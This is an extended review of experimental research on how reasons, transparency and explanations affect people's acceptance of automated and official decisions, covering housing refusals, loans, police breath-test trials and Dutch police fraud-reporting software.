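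All three refusals had simple grounds. M had no wife or minor child in Hamburg, the daycare centres were full, and Ms. A lacked credits. An agency applying a fixed rule can truthfully give such reasons, but one that predicts which tenants will become homeless could at best write that facts like the applicant's tend to go with lower risk. Henning and Langenbach used the same sentences for human and machine decisions so that they could compare them, and no participant rated a letter explaining a prediction.

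### Reasons or access

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argued on theoretical grounds that agencies would gain more from explaining their rationale than from opening up the whole process. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested a similar idea in an experiment that separated two parts of algorithmic transparency, accessibility (whether people can access the algorithm) and explainability (whether they can learn why it produced its result).

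In Grimmelikhuijsen's study, participants read about either a visa denial, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explaining the algorithm affected trust more than making it accessible did. It also increased trust in the human decision-maker, so a good explanation of the software may improve the reputation of the official who uses it. But the effects were not consistent across the two decisions, and Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that access alone would not secure citizens' trust.

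Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the experiment in China. Explainability again raised trust, so the first result is less likely to have been specific to the Netherlands. Accessibility also mattered this time, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. FORRT's atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed, which seems right because the finding about reasons was replicated but the finding that access adds little was not.

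Access might raise trust even if hardly anyone uses it. Few visa applicants will read source code, but applicants may take its availability as a sign that the agency has nothing to hide. In de Fine Licht's work on openness, outside cues likewise shaped people's beliefs more than actual openness did. If access works this way, an agency could easily fake it, for instance by publishing code that nobody could connect to a particular decision.

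The greater effect under discretion is plausible too. A visa officer who applies a fixed rule has little to explain beyond the rule, whereas someone suspected of fraud will want to know what the officials saw and how they weighed it. If this holds, Henning and Langenbach's results from rule-bound cases may understate the effect of giving reasons for discretionary decisions, where reasons are also harder to write. The benefit varied widely between their rule-bound cases, with an individual reason adding 0.63 points for M and 1.46 for Ms. L.

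Two other studies looked at transparency as a feature of a whole system. In a conjoint experiment, *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) had people in Britain choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. The systems differed in several features at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature contributed to the choice. More transparency raised both acceptance and perceived procedural fairness, as did higher accuracy, a way to appeal, lower cost and keeping private companies out. In the Netherlands, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports that any explanation raised trust.

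British respondents were choosing a system, as a voter or councillor might, and had not been refused a permit themselves. A person can reasonably prefer a transparent visa system in general and still be infuriated by the explanation they get when their own visa is refused.

The Finnish evidence concerns a more sensitive service, child protection. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments with a representative sample of 3,245 citizens and with 842 top-level public administrators. Transparency about the algorithm and human discretion over the decision both raised perceived legitimacy, with larger effects among the administrators. An earlier conference paper on the citizen survey, *AI in the Public Eye*, describes the decisions as automated assessments of what help a family needs. The researchers predicted there that citizens would value disclosure of the algorithm more than civil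 servants do, because the public associates openness with democracy, but they found the opposite.

The Finnish result suggests that senior officials who commission these systems will tend to overestimate how much transparency matters to families. Families also find a transparent algorithm more legitimate than a secret one, but on average the difference is smaller for them than for officials. The experiment tested disclosure of the algorithm, not whether families would think better of an assessment after learning which facts about their own household had led to it.

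### Notices, audits and bad reasons

Martin and Waldman (2022) seem to contradict all this in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, where they found that notices and impact statements do not generally make people see algorithmic decisions as more legitimate. They ran nine surveys of American online workers, each with 384 to 538 respondents, about companies' decisions on which advertisements or songs people get, whether a platform removes a video, who gets a job and which insurance claims a firm pays.

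Respondents read 20 to 30 short scenarios and moved a slider, scored from −100 to +100, to show how much they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". In some surveys, the scenario ended with a safeguard: the company notified people that a computer had decided, assessed the system's impact, paid for an annual outside audit, hired a professional to oversee the system, or allowed appeals to a review board.

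In a survey that mentioned neither the result nor any dubious criteria, impact assessments and professional oversight each scored about 6.5 points lower than a notice, and audits scored 3 points lower. Only appeals scored higher, by 4.5 points. Martin and Waldman had expected stronger safeguards to score higher. The audit scenario's mention of bias may have reminded respondents that the system could be biased, but the researchers did not test this.

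These comparisons use the notice as their baseline, so they cannot show the effect of a notice by itself. Comparing two of the surveys gives a rough answer. Respondents who read only about the decision rated it 25.5 on average, while those who also read about one of the safeguards rated it 18.6. This is weak evidence because the two groups were different people, but it gives no sign that mentioning safeguards helps.

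None of the safeguards is an explanation, and respondents already knew from the first line of the scenario that a computer had decided. Henning and Langenbach's automated letter without reasons also only gave notice, and it got the lowest ratings in their experiment. The two studies agree on this point.

The scenarios also included another kind of reason, which shows how much the positive results depend on the grounds being acceptable. In some surveys, respondents read that the company had based its decision partly on people's online activity, the day of the week, or their race and ethnicity. When Martin and Waldman added these grounds to the decision alone, the average rating fell from 25.5 to −14.1. Race lowered ratings the most. Respondents rated a favourable decision based partly on race at −34, compared with −4 for an unfavourable decision with no such disclosure.

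Some of them may have taken "legitimate" to mean "legal", which would help to explain the size of the drop. Even if they did, the main lesson for an agency is still that whether an explanation raises ratings depends on the rule as well as on the writing. Ms. L's letter raised ratings because "the centres are full" is a reason most people accept. If the true reason had been that her postcode counted against her, an honest letter would probably have been rated lower than a refusal without reasons, and rightly so.

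The right to appeal helped mainly when the result was bad. It raised the average from −4 to 18 after a bad result, still well below the average after a good result, which was 33 without an appeal and 36 with one. The larger effect after a bad result matches the pattern in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review. Henning and Langenbach could not look for this pattern because every applicant in their experiment was refused.

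In a companion study on government, the same two researchers found that notices did help. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked about filling potholes, funding schools, patrolling neighbourhoods, allocating health services and releasing prisoners on parole. Another 294 online workers rated decisions by a computer program, and 305 rated decisions by people. Average ratings on the same slider were as follows.

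| Decision | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Computer, with no notice to citizens and no oversight | −26.4 |
| Computer, with a notice to citizens | −3.9 |
| Computer, with a professional overseeing it | 8.9 |
| Human | −8.7 |

In the government study, a notice made a difference of about 22 points. Different baselines explain much of the gap between this result and the study of companies. In the government study, the version without a notice told respondents that the organisation did not notify citizens or provide oversight, rather than leaving the subject unmentioned. People seem to rate an agency lower for hiding an algorithm more reliably than they rate it higher for mentioning one. That fits the theory that openness mainly removes suspicion, and it implies that a notice has little effect where nobody had suspected anything.

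Accuracy mattered about as much as a notice. Each scenario gave an error rate between 10 and 50 percent, and each 10-percentage-point increase in that rate lowered the rating of computer decisions by about 11 points. Raising the error rate by 20 percentage points would therefore cancel most of the benefit of a notice.

The human-automation gap did not appear in these figures either. Human decisions scored below computer decisions that came with a notice, partly because respondents marked people down more than computers for making mistakes and for relying on data from citizens' web browsing. Henning and Langenbach's participants knew nothing about error rates or data sources, so the gap in their study may reflect what people assume about a machine when they have little other information.

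### Judging a stranger's letter

Participants who read that the centres are full have no grounds to doubt it, because the researchers invented the centres. A real Ms. L might know a family that got a place in one last week, and the experiments leave out the disputes and corrections that would follow.

In all three of Henning and Langenbach's cases, participants who had dealt with the procedure, or were close to someone who had, rated the decision 0.21 to 0.26 points higher than other participants did. Familiarity with a system may make people more tolerant of it, or people with good experiences may be more willing to report them. The analysis compares the two groups' average ratings across all letters, so it cannot show whether reasons work better or worse for people with this experience.

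The format of a survey also affects the answers. Martin and Waldman's respondents spent about ten minutes on their scenarios, or roughly 20 to 30 seconds on each. They saw the safeguards change from one scenario to the next, which probably drew their attention to differences that a person with a single letter would miss. Henning and Langenbach's participants saw only one kind of letter, so they could not compare a bare refusal with a fuller one. This design is closer to real life, which makes the large effects of individual reasons more impressive.

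Participants answered immediately, and there was no follow-up a year later. A parent who reads for the third year running that the centres are full may find the explanation less satisfying each time, which would offset some of the long-term trust that Tyler expects fair treatment to build.

Participants also had no child to place, so they could not act on what they read. The counterfactual letter gave Ms. L the most useful information of the five, that a bilingual centre further from home might have had room for her daughter, yet participants rated it less fair than the letter that only reported full centres. A parent with six months before the start of daycare might have phoned the other centre right away.

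## What does an explanation have to say, and does an empty one work too?

In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, the letters that participants rated fairest were longer and more specific. Other researchers have varied the amount of information and the kind of reason separately. Most studied decisions by companies rather than public agencies, in loans, insurance or online shopping. Some also included wrong decisions to test whether the explanations people like also help them notice errors.

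### How much to tell people

In *Explanations that backfire*, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022) had 573 people judge an AI system that either ranked patients for treatment or forecast which offenders would commit another crime. Participants got no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Opaque explanations reduced trust and understanding. Simple explanations affected both more strongly than detailed ones did, and Ferguson and colleagues discuss information overload as a reason. The amount of explanation made no difference to how fair people thought the system was, but they thought the system that forecast reoffending was less fair than the one that ranked patients.

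Ferguson's study appeared only as a short abstract without effect sizes, so the advantage of simple explanations could be large or trivial. The lack of any effect on fairness is surprising, given the gain of nearly a point and a half for Ms. L's individual reason. But Ferguson's participants rated an AI system, while Henning and Langenbach's rated a refusal to a particular person, and a reason may improve ratings of a single decision more than ratings of the system behind it.

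Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, found that people wanted more information. They trained a model on past decisions about home loans and showed 397 people applicants the model had refused. They divided the participants into four groups and gave each successive group everything the previous one got, plus more. Participants rated on 5-point scales whether they had received adequate information and how trustworthy the system was.

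| What participants learned | Adequate information | Trustworthiness | Share who wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had refused the loan | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also that the decision was automated, and the applicant's details on the 11 factors the system used | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also the order of importance of the factors | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three changes, any one of which would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

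The ratings for adequate information rise steadily, but people given more information will almost inevitably rate it as more adequate, so trust is a better test. Trust rose by half a point from the top of the table to the bottom, mostly when the order of importance was added. The three counterfactuals added only 0.08, which could easily be chance. Information may also reduce trust a little. In the statistical model, extra information raised trust by making people feel adequately informed, but among people who felt equally well informed, those given more information trusted the system slightly less.

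The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Schoeffer and colleagues kept their explanations short to avoid overload, so even their fullest version may have been closer to Ferguson's simple explanation than to the detailed one. They also cite René Kizilcec's conclusion that too much transparency can be as bad for trust as too little. Participants in the Schoeffer study were 26 on average, and nearly half were students. Those who thought they knew more about AI also felt better informed, so typical housing applicants might be overloaded sooner.

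The written comments show how answering one question raises another. People who knew only that the company had refused the loan asked why. Those who saw the list of factors asked why the company used these and not others, such as the applicant's previous loans. One participant who had the fullest information objected to finding gender on the list and wanted to know how much it counted, although gender was ranked last in importance. A letter cannot settle that complaint by describing the system more fully, because the participant was disputing the company's choice of factors.

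The counterfactuals also left out credit history, the most important factor, because Schoeffer and colleagues limited them to things an applicant could plausibly change, such as the size of the loan. A company that sent only the counterfactuals would be giving useful advice without revealing the most important factor in its decisions.

### Four ways to explain a prediction

None of the letters to Ms. L, M or Ms. A explained a statistical prediction. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tried out four ways of doing so. In one of their cases, an insurer's computer predicts how likely drivers are to have an accident and does not give a driver called Sarah the cheapest premium. The insurer could explain this by

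- listing the facts about Sarah and how much each counted for or against her, which is a kind of individual reason;
- stating how much each fact would have to change for her to qualify, which is a counterfactual explanation;
- giving statistics for people of her age, gender or occupation;
- describing Claire, a past customer with a similar record, who had an accident the following year.

In an online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases in which a decision had gone against someone, with the same style of explanation every time or none at all. The style generally made no significant difference to how fair or deserved they thought the decisions were. In a second experiment, 65 people read about one applicant who had been turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. This time the style did make a difference, and explanations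 that compared the applicant with a past customer did worst, most consistently when set against counterfactual explanations.

An applicant for public housing normally gets one letter from one authority, which is more like the first experiment, where the kind of explanation hardly mattered. But Henning and Langenbach's participants also saw only one kind of letter, and their ratings differed a lot depending on which kind they saw. The most likely reason for the different results is that everyone in the study by Binns and colleagues had already read the relevant facts about Sarah in the case description, so the explanations only rearranged what they knew. Ms. L's individual reason, by contrast, contained the one fact that decided her case, which readers of the bare refusal never learned.

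Binns and colleagues also had 19 people think aloud in a laboratory. Several objected to statistical prediction itself, and one complained that the system was "reducing a human being to a percentage". Others pointed out that one person's failure proves nothing about another. That may be why the story about Claire did badly, since it makes especially plain that the insurer is judging one driver by what happened to another. If this held generally, one of the most candid ways for an agency to describe its predictive model would also be among the least popular.

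Participants were happier with a refusal when it came with a realistic alternative. One participant approved of telling a loan applicant that another £2,000 of income would have been enough. Participants strongly objected to refusals based on things nobody can change, such as gender or place of birth.

### A sentence about customers' well-being

Companies often cannot explain a complex model or do not want to reveal how it works. *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm* (Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a purpose explanation would work instead. The researchers worked with an e-commerce platform whose algorithm blocked purchases when it estimated that the buyer's account held too little money, but let some highly trusted customers go ahead on the assumption that they would soon top up.

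INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, the researchers' account for a business school's magazine, describes the experiment, which covered 16,399 declined purchases worth about $164 on average. In the standard message, the company told customers it had blocked the purchase "due to customer-related issues". For every seventh purchase, the researchers added one sentence: "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers."

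Customers who got the extra sentence were 7.4 percent less likely to contact customer support. When they got in touch, the company closed their enquiries nearly two hours sooner on average. Their purchase completion rate was no lower than that of other customers, so the sentence does not seem to have simply discouraged them from sorting out the problem.

According to INSEAD Knowledge, every customer who got the standard message contacted support. That is odd, because even after a badly worded refusal of a $164 purchase, some people would normally give up and shop elsewhere. Perhaps contacting support was the only way to release a blocked purchase, or perhaps the company set the baseline at 100 to keep its real contact rate confidential. About 2,340 purchases carried the extra sentence, so if the baseline really was 100 percent, the sentence prevented roughly 170 contacts. If only 30 percent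 of customers normally got in touch, the same relative drop would be about 50 contacts.

The standard message gave "customer-related issues" as the reason, which told customers nothing useful. The Marketing Science Institute (MSI) calls this message "placebic" in its summary of the research, meaning that any effect it has is like a placebo's. The field experiment therefore compared a purpose explanation with an empty one, and the purpose explanation did better. Laboratory experiments by the same team also found that purpose explanations protected customers' satisfaction better than empty ones. Social psychologists have long known that people comply more readily with a request that comes with any justification, even a meaningless one, and the empty explanation in Henning and Langenbach's letters did raise ratings a little. An empty explanation seems to be slightly better than none, but worse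 than most alternatives.

The added sentence was not very informative, since customers still did not learn that the company thought they were short of money. It arguably also flattered the company, which had its own reasons for not letting people buy things they could not pay for.

In the follow-up experiments, participants failed a test of visual perception. If they could try again, an explanation of what they had got wrong satisfied them more than a general statement of purpose, and it made them more likely to retake the test. If they could not, the two were equally satisfying, and both were better than no explanation. Most public decisions resemble the first situation. A housing applicant can reapply, correct her file or appeal, so a general statement of purpose would leave out information she could use.

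Another experiment surprised participants with extra questions at the end. Some read that the questions served a scientific aim, while others read that the researchers had singled them out to get more unpaid work. The second group was less satisfied than the first but more satisfied than people who got no explanation. In a further test, participants liked a purpose explanation least when they were also told that "a complicated black-box algorithm" had selected them and that nobody could explain it. Ferguson and colleagues likewise found that opaque explanations reduced trust.

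*Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the work, reports that people considered purpose explanations fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, ratings fell sharply when people learned that a company had used race. If two public agencies ran the same unfair system, the one that described its goal would therefore look better than the one that disclosed its criteria.

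All of this concerns a company, whose shoppers can spend their $164 elsewhere, while an applicant cannot choose a different housing authority. A company also wants fewer calls to its support line, but for a public agency, fewer calls would be as ambiguous as a low appeal rate.

### Accepting the wrong answer

Some of the acceptance that explanations produce may be undeserved. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This false sense of understanding could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. If Fang and colleagues' Chinese participants trusted an accessible algorithm more for the same reason, we can learn little about the algorithm from their extra trust.

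Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when the model is biased. They took data on about 14,000 small loans and assigned each borrower an invented gender in a way that made women late to repay more often than men. One version of their model used gender directly. The other used the borrower's university, so it could penalise women by penalising people from women's colleges. Among the first ten applicants each participant saw, the model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two of the five women. The women's rate was two thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold that American anti-discrimination law treats as a warning sign.

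The 350 participants made their own prediction for each applicant after seeing the model's. Some also saw a chart of how much each fact had counted towards the model's prediction. Participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but they did not notice the unfairness when it showed universities. With either chart, they predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than participants without a chart did. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of questioning them.

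Following the model was reasonable for participants trying only to predict repayment. The researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often, and participants who saw a chart made more accurate predictions overall. When participants with charts also learned that the model favoured men and which colleges had mostly female students, they recognised the unfairness more often and treated women more equally.

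These people were playing the lender, so the result applies most directly to officials who check a computer's recommendations. The same is true of an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with advice from an AI system. Explanations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct, so the students' accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

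In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants used an AI system's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. They overrode the system more often when explanations revealed that it penalised women or people who were not white. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Officials with targets to meet might also avoid explanations.

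### Spotting errors in a refusal

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, put participants closer to the position of an affected person. Working with the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, they asked 8,860 adults to imagine applying for a credit card and to judge five decisions. They warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

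Three of the five decisions were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used a record of debt collection that the applicant did not have. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection alone. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. All participants saw the applicant's full details, and the researchers varied the explanation in the lender's letter. The simplest explanation listed every fact on file, its source and the average for past applicants, without indicating which facts had mattered. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had used and how important each was. The third gave the source, average and importance of each fact used, and the fourth added the exact rule. FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the letters. In one, the rule was to accept applicants with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer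 than 0.5 late payments, which means none of either.

| | All facts on file | Facts used | Facts used, with averages and sources | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Spotted the false debt record | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
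| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

The people who learned most about how the algorithm worked were the most satisfied with their information and the worst at judging its decisions. Among people with only the plain list, 49 percent accepted the refusal of the applicant earning £280,000, compared with 69 percent of those who also had the rule. The explanations raised acceptance only of refusals that the researchers had designed to be wrong. They made no significant difference to the two correct decisions, which over 90 percent of every group accepted.

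Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Extra information may make an error harder to see because people have more to read. People who know the rule may also check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. The second reason fits the figures better, since adding the rule did the most harm when the rule itself was at fault.

The experiment compared a broad list of facts with a narrower account of the algorithm's workings. It had no group without any explanation, so it cannot show that explaining is worse than silence. The word "wrong" also needs care, because participants could check the false debt record against the applicant's details, but in the other two cases they had to guess that a high earner would keep up the payments. It is not foolish to accept a result after seeing that the lender applied its stated rule correctly. A housing authority would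 usually be at fault if it ignored its own published rule because one applicant seemed deserving. In such a case, a refused applicant's complaint is about the rule itself, and she has to notice that before she can make it.

### Two ways to count votes

People can sometimes judge both a rule and how it is applied. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) studied participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. A newer rule, the Method of Equal Shares, divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

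Suppose 100 residents vote on how to spend 100,000 francs, and every project costs 20,000. Sixty of them live in the north and support five northern projects, while the other forty support five southern ones. Under the usual rule, the north gets all five projects. Under equal shares, each resident has 1,000 francs to spend, so northerners can pay for three projects and southerners for two.

Yang and colleagues had 180 students in Zurich vote in a fictional programme on 24 projects adapted from real proposals to the city. The students then saw two possible outcomes, one from equal shares and one from the usual rule, labelled only Method A and Method B. Even without an explanation, 87 percent rated the equal shares outcome as fairer. Its fairness rating averaged 3.61 on a 5-point scale, against 2.99 for the usual rule. One group then got an explanation of how the two methods worked, a second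 saw how many voters had got a project they had voted for, and a third saw how the money was spread across districts and kinds of project. Afterwards, equal shares averaged 3.93 and the usual rule 2.97.

Only one of the two ratings rose, though both should have if explanations simply soothed people. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a related finding by Lee and colleagues that some people think an algorithm is less fair once they understand it, if their own idea of fairness differs from the one it follows.

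The budgeting result is still modest evidence that explanations improve judgement. Every group got an explanation, so some of the rise might have come from asking the question twice. The students also preferred equal shares beforehand, so the explanations may have given them arguments for an opinion they already held. In the group that learned how the methods worked, only 49 percent felt they understood equal shares well, compared with 87 percent for the usual rule. They may have approved of the general idea of an equal budget for everyone without understanding the method.

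Under the usual rule, students thought the outcome fairer the more of their own projects it funded, but there was no significant link of this kind under equal shares. Procedural justice researchers have been looking for something close to this, a rule whose fairness people can recognise even when they lose, although these students lost nothing real.

### What the reader can check

A housing authority could give the same purpose explanation, that homes go first to the households that need them most, for a correct refusal and a mistaken one, and it would be equally soothing in both cases. The same is true of an empty explanation, so neither can help an applicant find out whether her refusal is mistaken. Comfort has some value to a person whose refusal is correct and final. But the authority does not know in advance which refusals are mistaken, so an explanation that calms everyone will also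 calm the people who ought to appeal.

An individual reason informs the applicant's judgement because it contains claims she can check. The applicant with 62 points can see that the authority has credited her with four years on the list instead of seven. Nearly everyone in the credit experiment caught this kind of error, whichever letter they had.

The itemised points help less if the fault lies in what the authority chose to count. Suppose her daughter has asthma, their temporary flat is damp, and the rule gives no points for the state of an applicant's present home. She could check every line of the sum, find it correct and conclude that the authority had treated her properly. A letter that listed everything on her file, including the damp, and marked which items had earned points might prompt her to ask why the damp earned none. Belton and colleagues did not test a letter like this. Their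 broad list did not show which facts had counted, and their other letters omitted the facts that had not counted.

She would still have trouble judging the rule, because a refusal letter shows her the result of only one set of weights. The Zurich students could see what each way of counting would fund. To give housing applicants a similar comparison, the authority would have to publish who would have got this year's 200 homes under different weights, for instance if severe medical need had earned 20 points instead of 30.

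## What happens when police explain themselves or their software?

Most participants in the experiments so far had nothing at stake, because they were rating decisions about invented people or imagined applications. Police researchers have tested explanations on drivers whom officers had just pulled over. Neither of the two main trials involved an algorithm, so they show how people react when an official gives reasons in person. The experiments on police software mostly use invented cases.

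### Breath tests in Queensland

Police in Queensland, Australia, stop drivers at random to test their breath for alcohol. In an ordinary stop, an officer asks the driver to blow into a device and waves them on if the result is negative. This takes about 20 seconds on average, according to *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013). That paper draws on a trial in which researchers randomly allocated 60 testing operations either to run as usual or to follow a script based on procedural justice theory. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports the trial's main results.

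Officers using the script greeted the driver, explained that they were testing to reduce alcohol-related accidents, and said how many people had died in such accidents in Queensland over the past year. According to the police magazine Blue Line, they added that they disliked having to tell families that a relative had been hurt or killed. They invited questions, handed over a community newsletter and finished with a courtesy, such as thanking the driver for wearing a seatbelt. Since the police chose cars at random, officers had no reason to give for stopping a particular driver, so the script politely explained the purpose of the stops.

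The researchers allotted 400 questionnaires to each ordinary operation but only 300 to each scripted one, because 300 scripted stops filled a four-hour shift and tired the officers. If they split the operations evenly, they allotted 21,000 questionnaires in total. About 13 percent of drivers, or roughly 2,700 people, replied.

Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely to report that their views on drinking and driving had changed. Their satisfaction with the police was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and their self-reported compliance was 0.07 standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen driver who heard the script would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen driver who did not about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the script had no effect. The University of Queensland (2011) announced that respectful dialogue "makes a big difference" to how citizens think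 of police, which overstates this result.

MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, reviewed the Queensland papers before running their own trial. They report that the script improved perceptions of police fairness, respect for the police, and trust and confidence in them, as well as satisfaction. A low response rate could have distorted these findings, since drivers annoyed by the longer stop may have thrown the questionnaire away. A later analysis found that the results would hold even with a moderate bias of that kind.

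A driver who passes the test loses only a minute or so. Procedural justice theory predicts that reasons matter most to people who get a bad result, so it predicts the smallest gain for most of these drivers. The trial is therefore good evidence that a short explanation can help a little in a routine encounter, but much weaker evidence about how a driver who failed the test, or an applicant who was refused a home, would respond to one.

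### A message card in Scotland

MacQueen and Bradford wanted to repeat the trial in Scotland, but police there may request a breath test only if they reasonably suspect that the driver has been drinking. They instead used Police Scotland's Christmas road safety campaign of 2013–14, in which officers stopped drivers and checked lights, tyres and other vehicle parts. They sorted the country's 20 road policing units into ten matched pairs and randomly picked one unit from each pair to try the new approach. Every unit worked as usual for the first week as a baseline.

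Officers thought a full script was too rigid, so the researchers worked with them on a card of key messages. Officers were to introduce themselves, explain specifically why they had stopped that driver and what they were about to do, and mention the campaign. If the checks found no problem, they were to thank the driver and apologise for taking up time. Drivers also got a leaflet about the reasons for the campaign. As designed, this was a fuller explanation than Queensland's, because it covered both the campaign's purpose and the reason for the individual stop.

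It did not work. The table shows how drivers' ratings of the stop changed between the first week and the rest of the campaign. Each rating combines several survey answers into one score with no natural unit.

| Drivers' rating | Change in units without the card | Change in units with the card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the officers' conduct | +0.14 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the officers | +0.13 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
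| Satisfaction with the stop | +0.12 | −0.09 | −0.21 |

The gaps for fairness and satisfaction were significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning chance alone would produce gaps that large somewhat less than one time in ten. The card had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on their perceived legitimacy, although all seven comparisons in the study were unfavourable.

The trial is fairly convincing evidence that the card failed to help, but weaker evidence that it did harm. MacQueen and Bradford conclude that something about the new approach damaged drivers' impressions, because nothing else systematically distinguished the two groups of units. But ratings in the units with the card hardly moved, and most of the gap in fairness comes from an unexplained improvement in the other units. The evidence for that improvement is thin. Drivers returned only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires,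 or 6.6 percent, and 39 percent of the replies came from two units, both working without the card. Those two supplied about three in five of the replies from units without the card, so a local change in either could have produced much of the gap.

One reason it failed to help is that Scottish officers already explained themselves. Across the whole trial, 87 percent of drivers said the police had been completely clear about why they had stopped them. In Queensland the script replaced near silence, so there was more room for improvement. MacQueen and Bradford offer several guesses about why extra explanation might even have made things worse:

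- The messages may have lengthened the stop. The Queensland researchers suggest that there is a "sweet spot", beyond which delay uses up the goodwill that a fair manner creates.
- Officers trying to remember every message may have fallen back on reading the card aloud, which would sound more bureaucratic than their usual conversation.
- The leaflet may have put people off, although the 20 drivers who could not recall getting one tended to be even more negative.

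The survey did not ask drivers how long the stop had taken, so it cannot test the first guess. In a later presentation, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, the same two researchers also mentioned police culture and organisational justice, which is roughly how fairly officers feel their force treats them. Scotland had merged eight regional forces into one only months before the trial, and many officers still identified with their old force. Officers who resent a new instruction from headquarters are unlikely to carry it out warmly.

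CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*, an entry in the US Justice Department's database of programmes, rates the Queensland approach "Promising". The two trials suggest that the benefit depends on what officials were doing before. A housing authority that sends refusals without reasons is in the same position as the Queensland police before their trial, but one whose staff already sit down with applicants and go through their points could lose something by replacing that conversation with a standard paragraph.

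### Advice not to report a fraud

Dutch police have used software since 2019 to help people who report online shopping fraud. It picks out basic facts from the report, such as whether the person has paid, and asks for anything missing. It then recommends either filing the report or taking another step, such as contacting a legal help desk. According to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, people can always ignore the advice, and the police process every report regardless.

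This software is easier to explain than most. Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex (2023) note in *Wat doet het ertoe dat je een mens bent?* that its rules come directly from the Dutch criminal code's article on fraud, so a person can follow the reasoning step by step. All three worked for the police's national AI laboratory.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports experiments with a mock version of the tool. As Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues describe in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, participants used it to report an online fraud, all got the same advice, and then chose whether to file the report. In the first experiment, with 717 people, one group read how the system had reached its advice, another read the reasons for it, and a third read both. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice,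 with little difference between the kinds. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues call the increase in trust "major".

The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested whether telling participants how they could get the result they wanted also helped. It did raise trust, though the effect was "limited but real". It seems participants mostly wanted to know that there was a reason, and gained less from knowing what to do next. A real victim who wants the money back might value the reason and the advice differently.

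The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. That would fit the idea that reasons make people feel respected. But every explanation in the first experiment contained some real information about the system or the case. Testing the suggestion properly would have required an empty explanation, and in Henning and Langenbach's study of refusal letters, an empty explanation achieved much less than an individual reason did.

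Their earlier account of the research, ALGOPOL's *Increasing trust in the police* (2021), gave more weight to the kind of explanation. This news item from the project behind the experiments reports a substantial effect from giving a reason specific to the case and only a small one from giving information about how the system works. According to the item, 72 percent of the people whom the real tool had advised not to report reported anyway, whereas in the experiment only 9.4 percent of participants given a case-specific reason did.

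The drop from 72 to 9.4 percent does not measure the effect of giving a reason, because the two figures describe different people in different situations. Users of the real tool believed that someone had cheated them out of money. Participants in the experiment had lost nothing and had nothing to gain from filing an imaginary report, so they would probably have followed the advice more often than real victims even without a reason. A better comparison would be between participants who were and were not given a reason in the same experiment.

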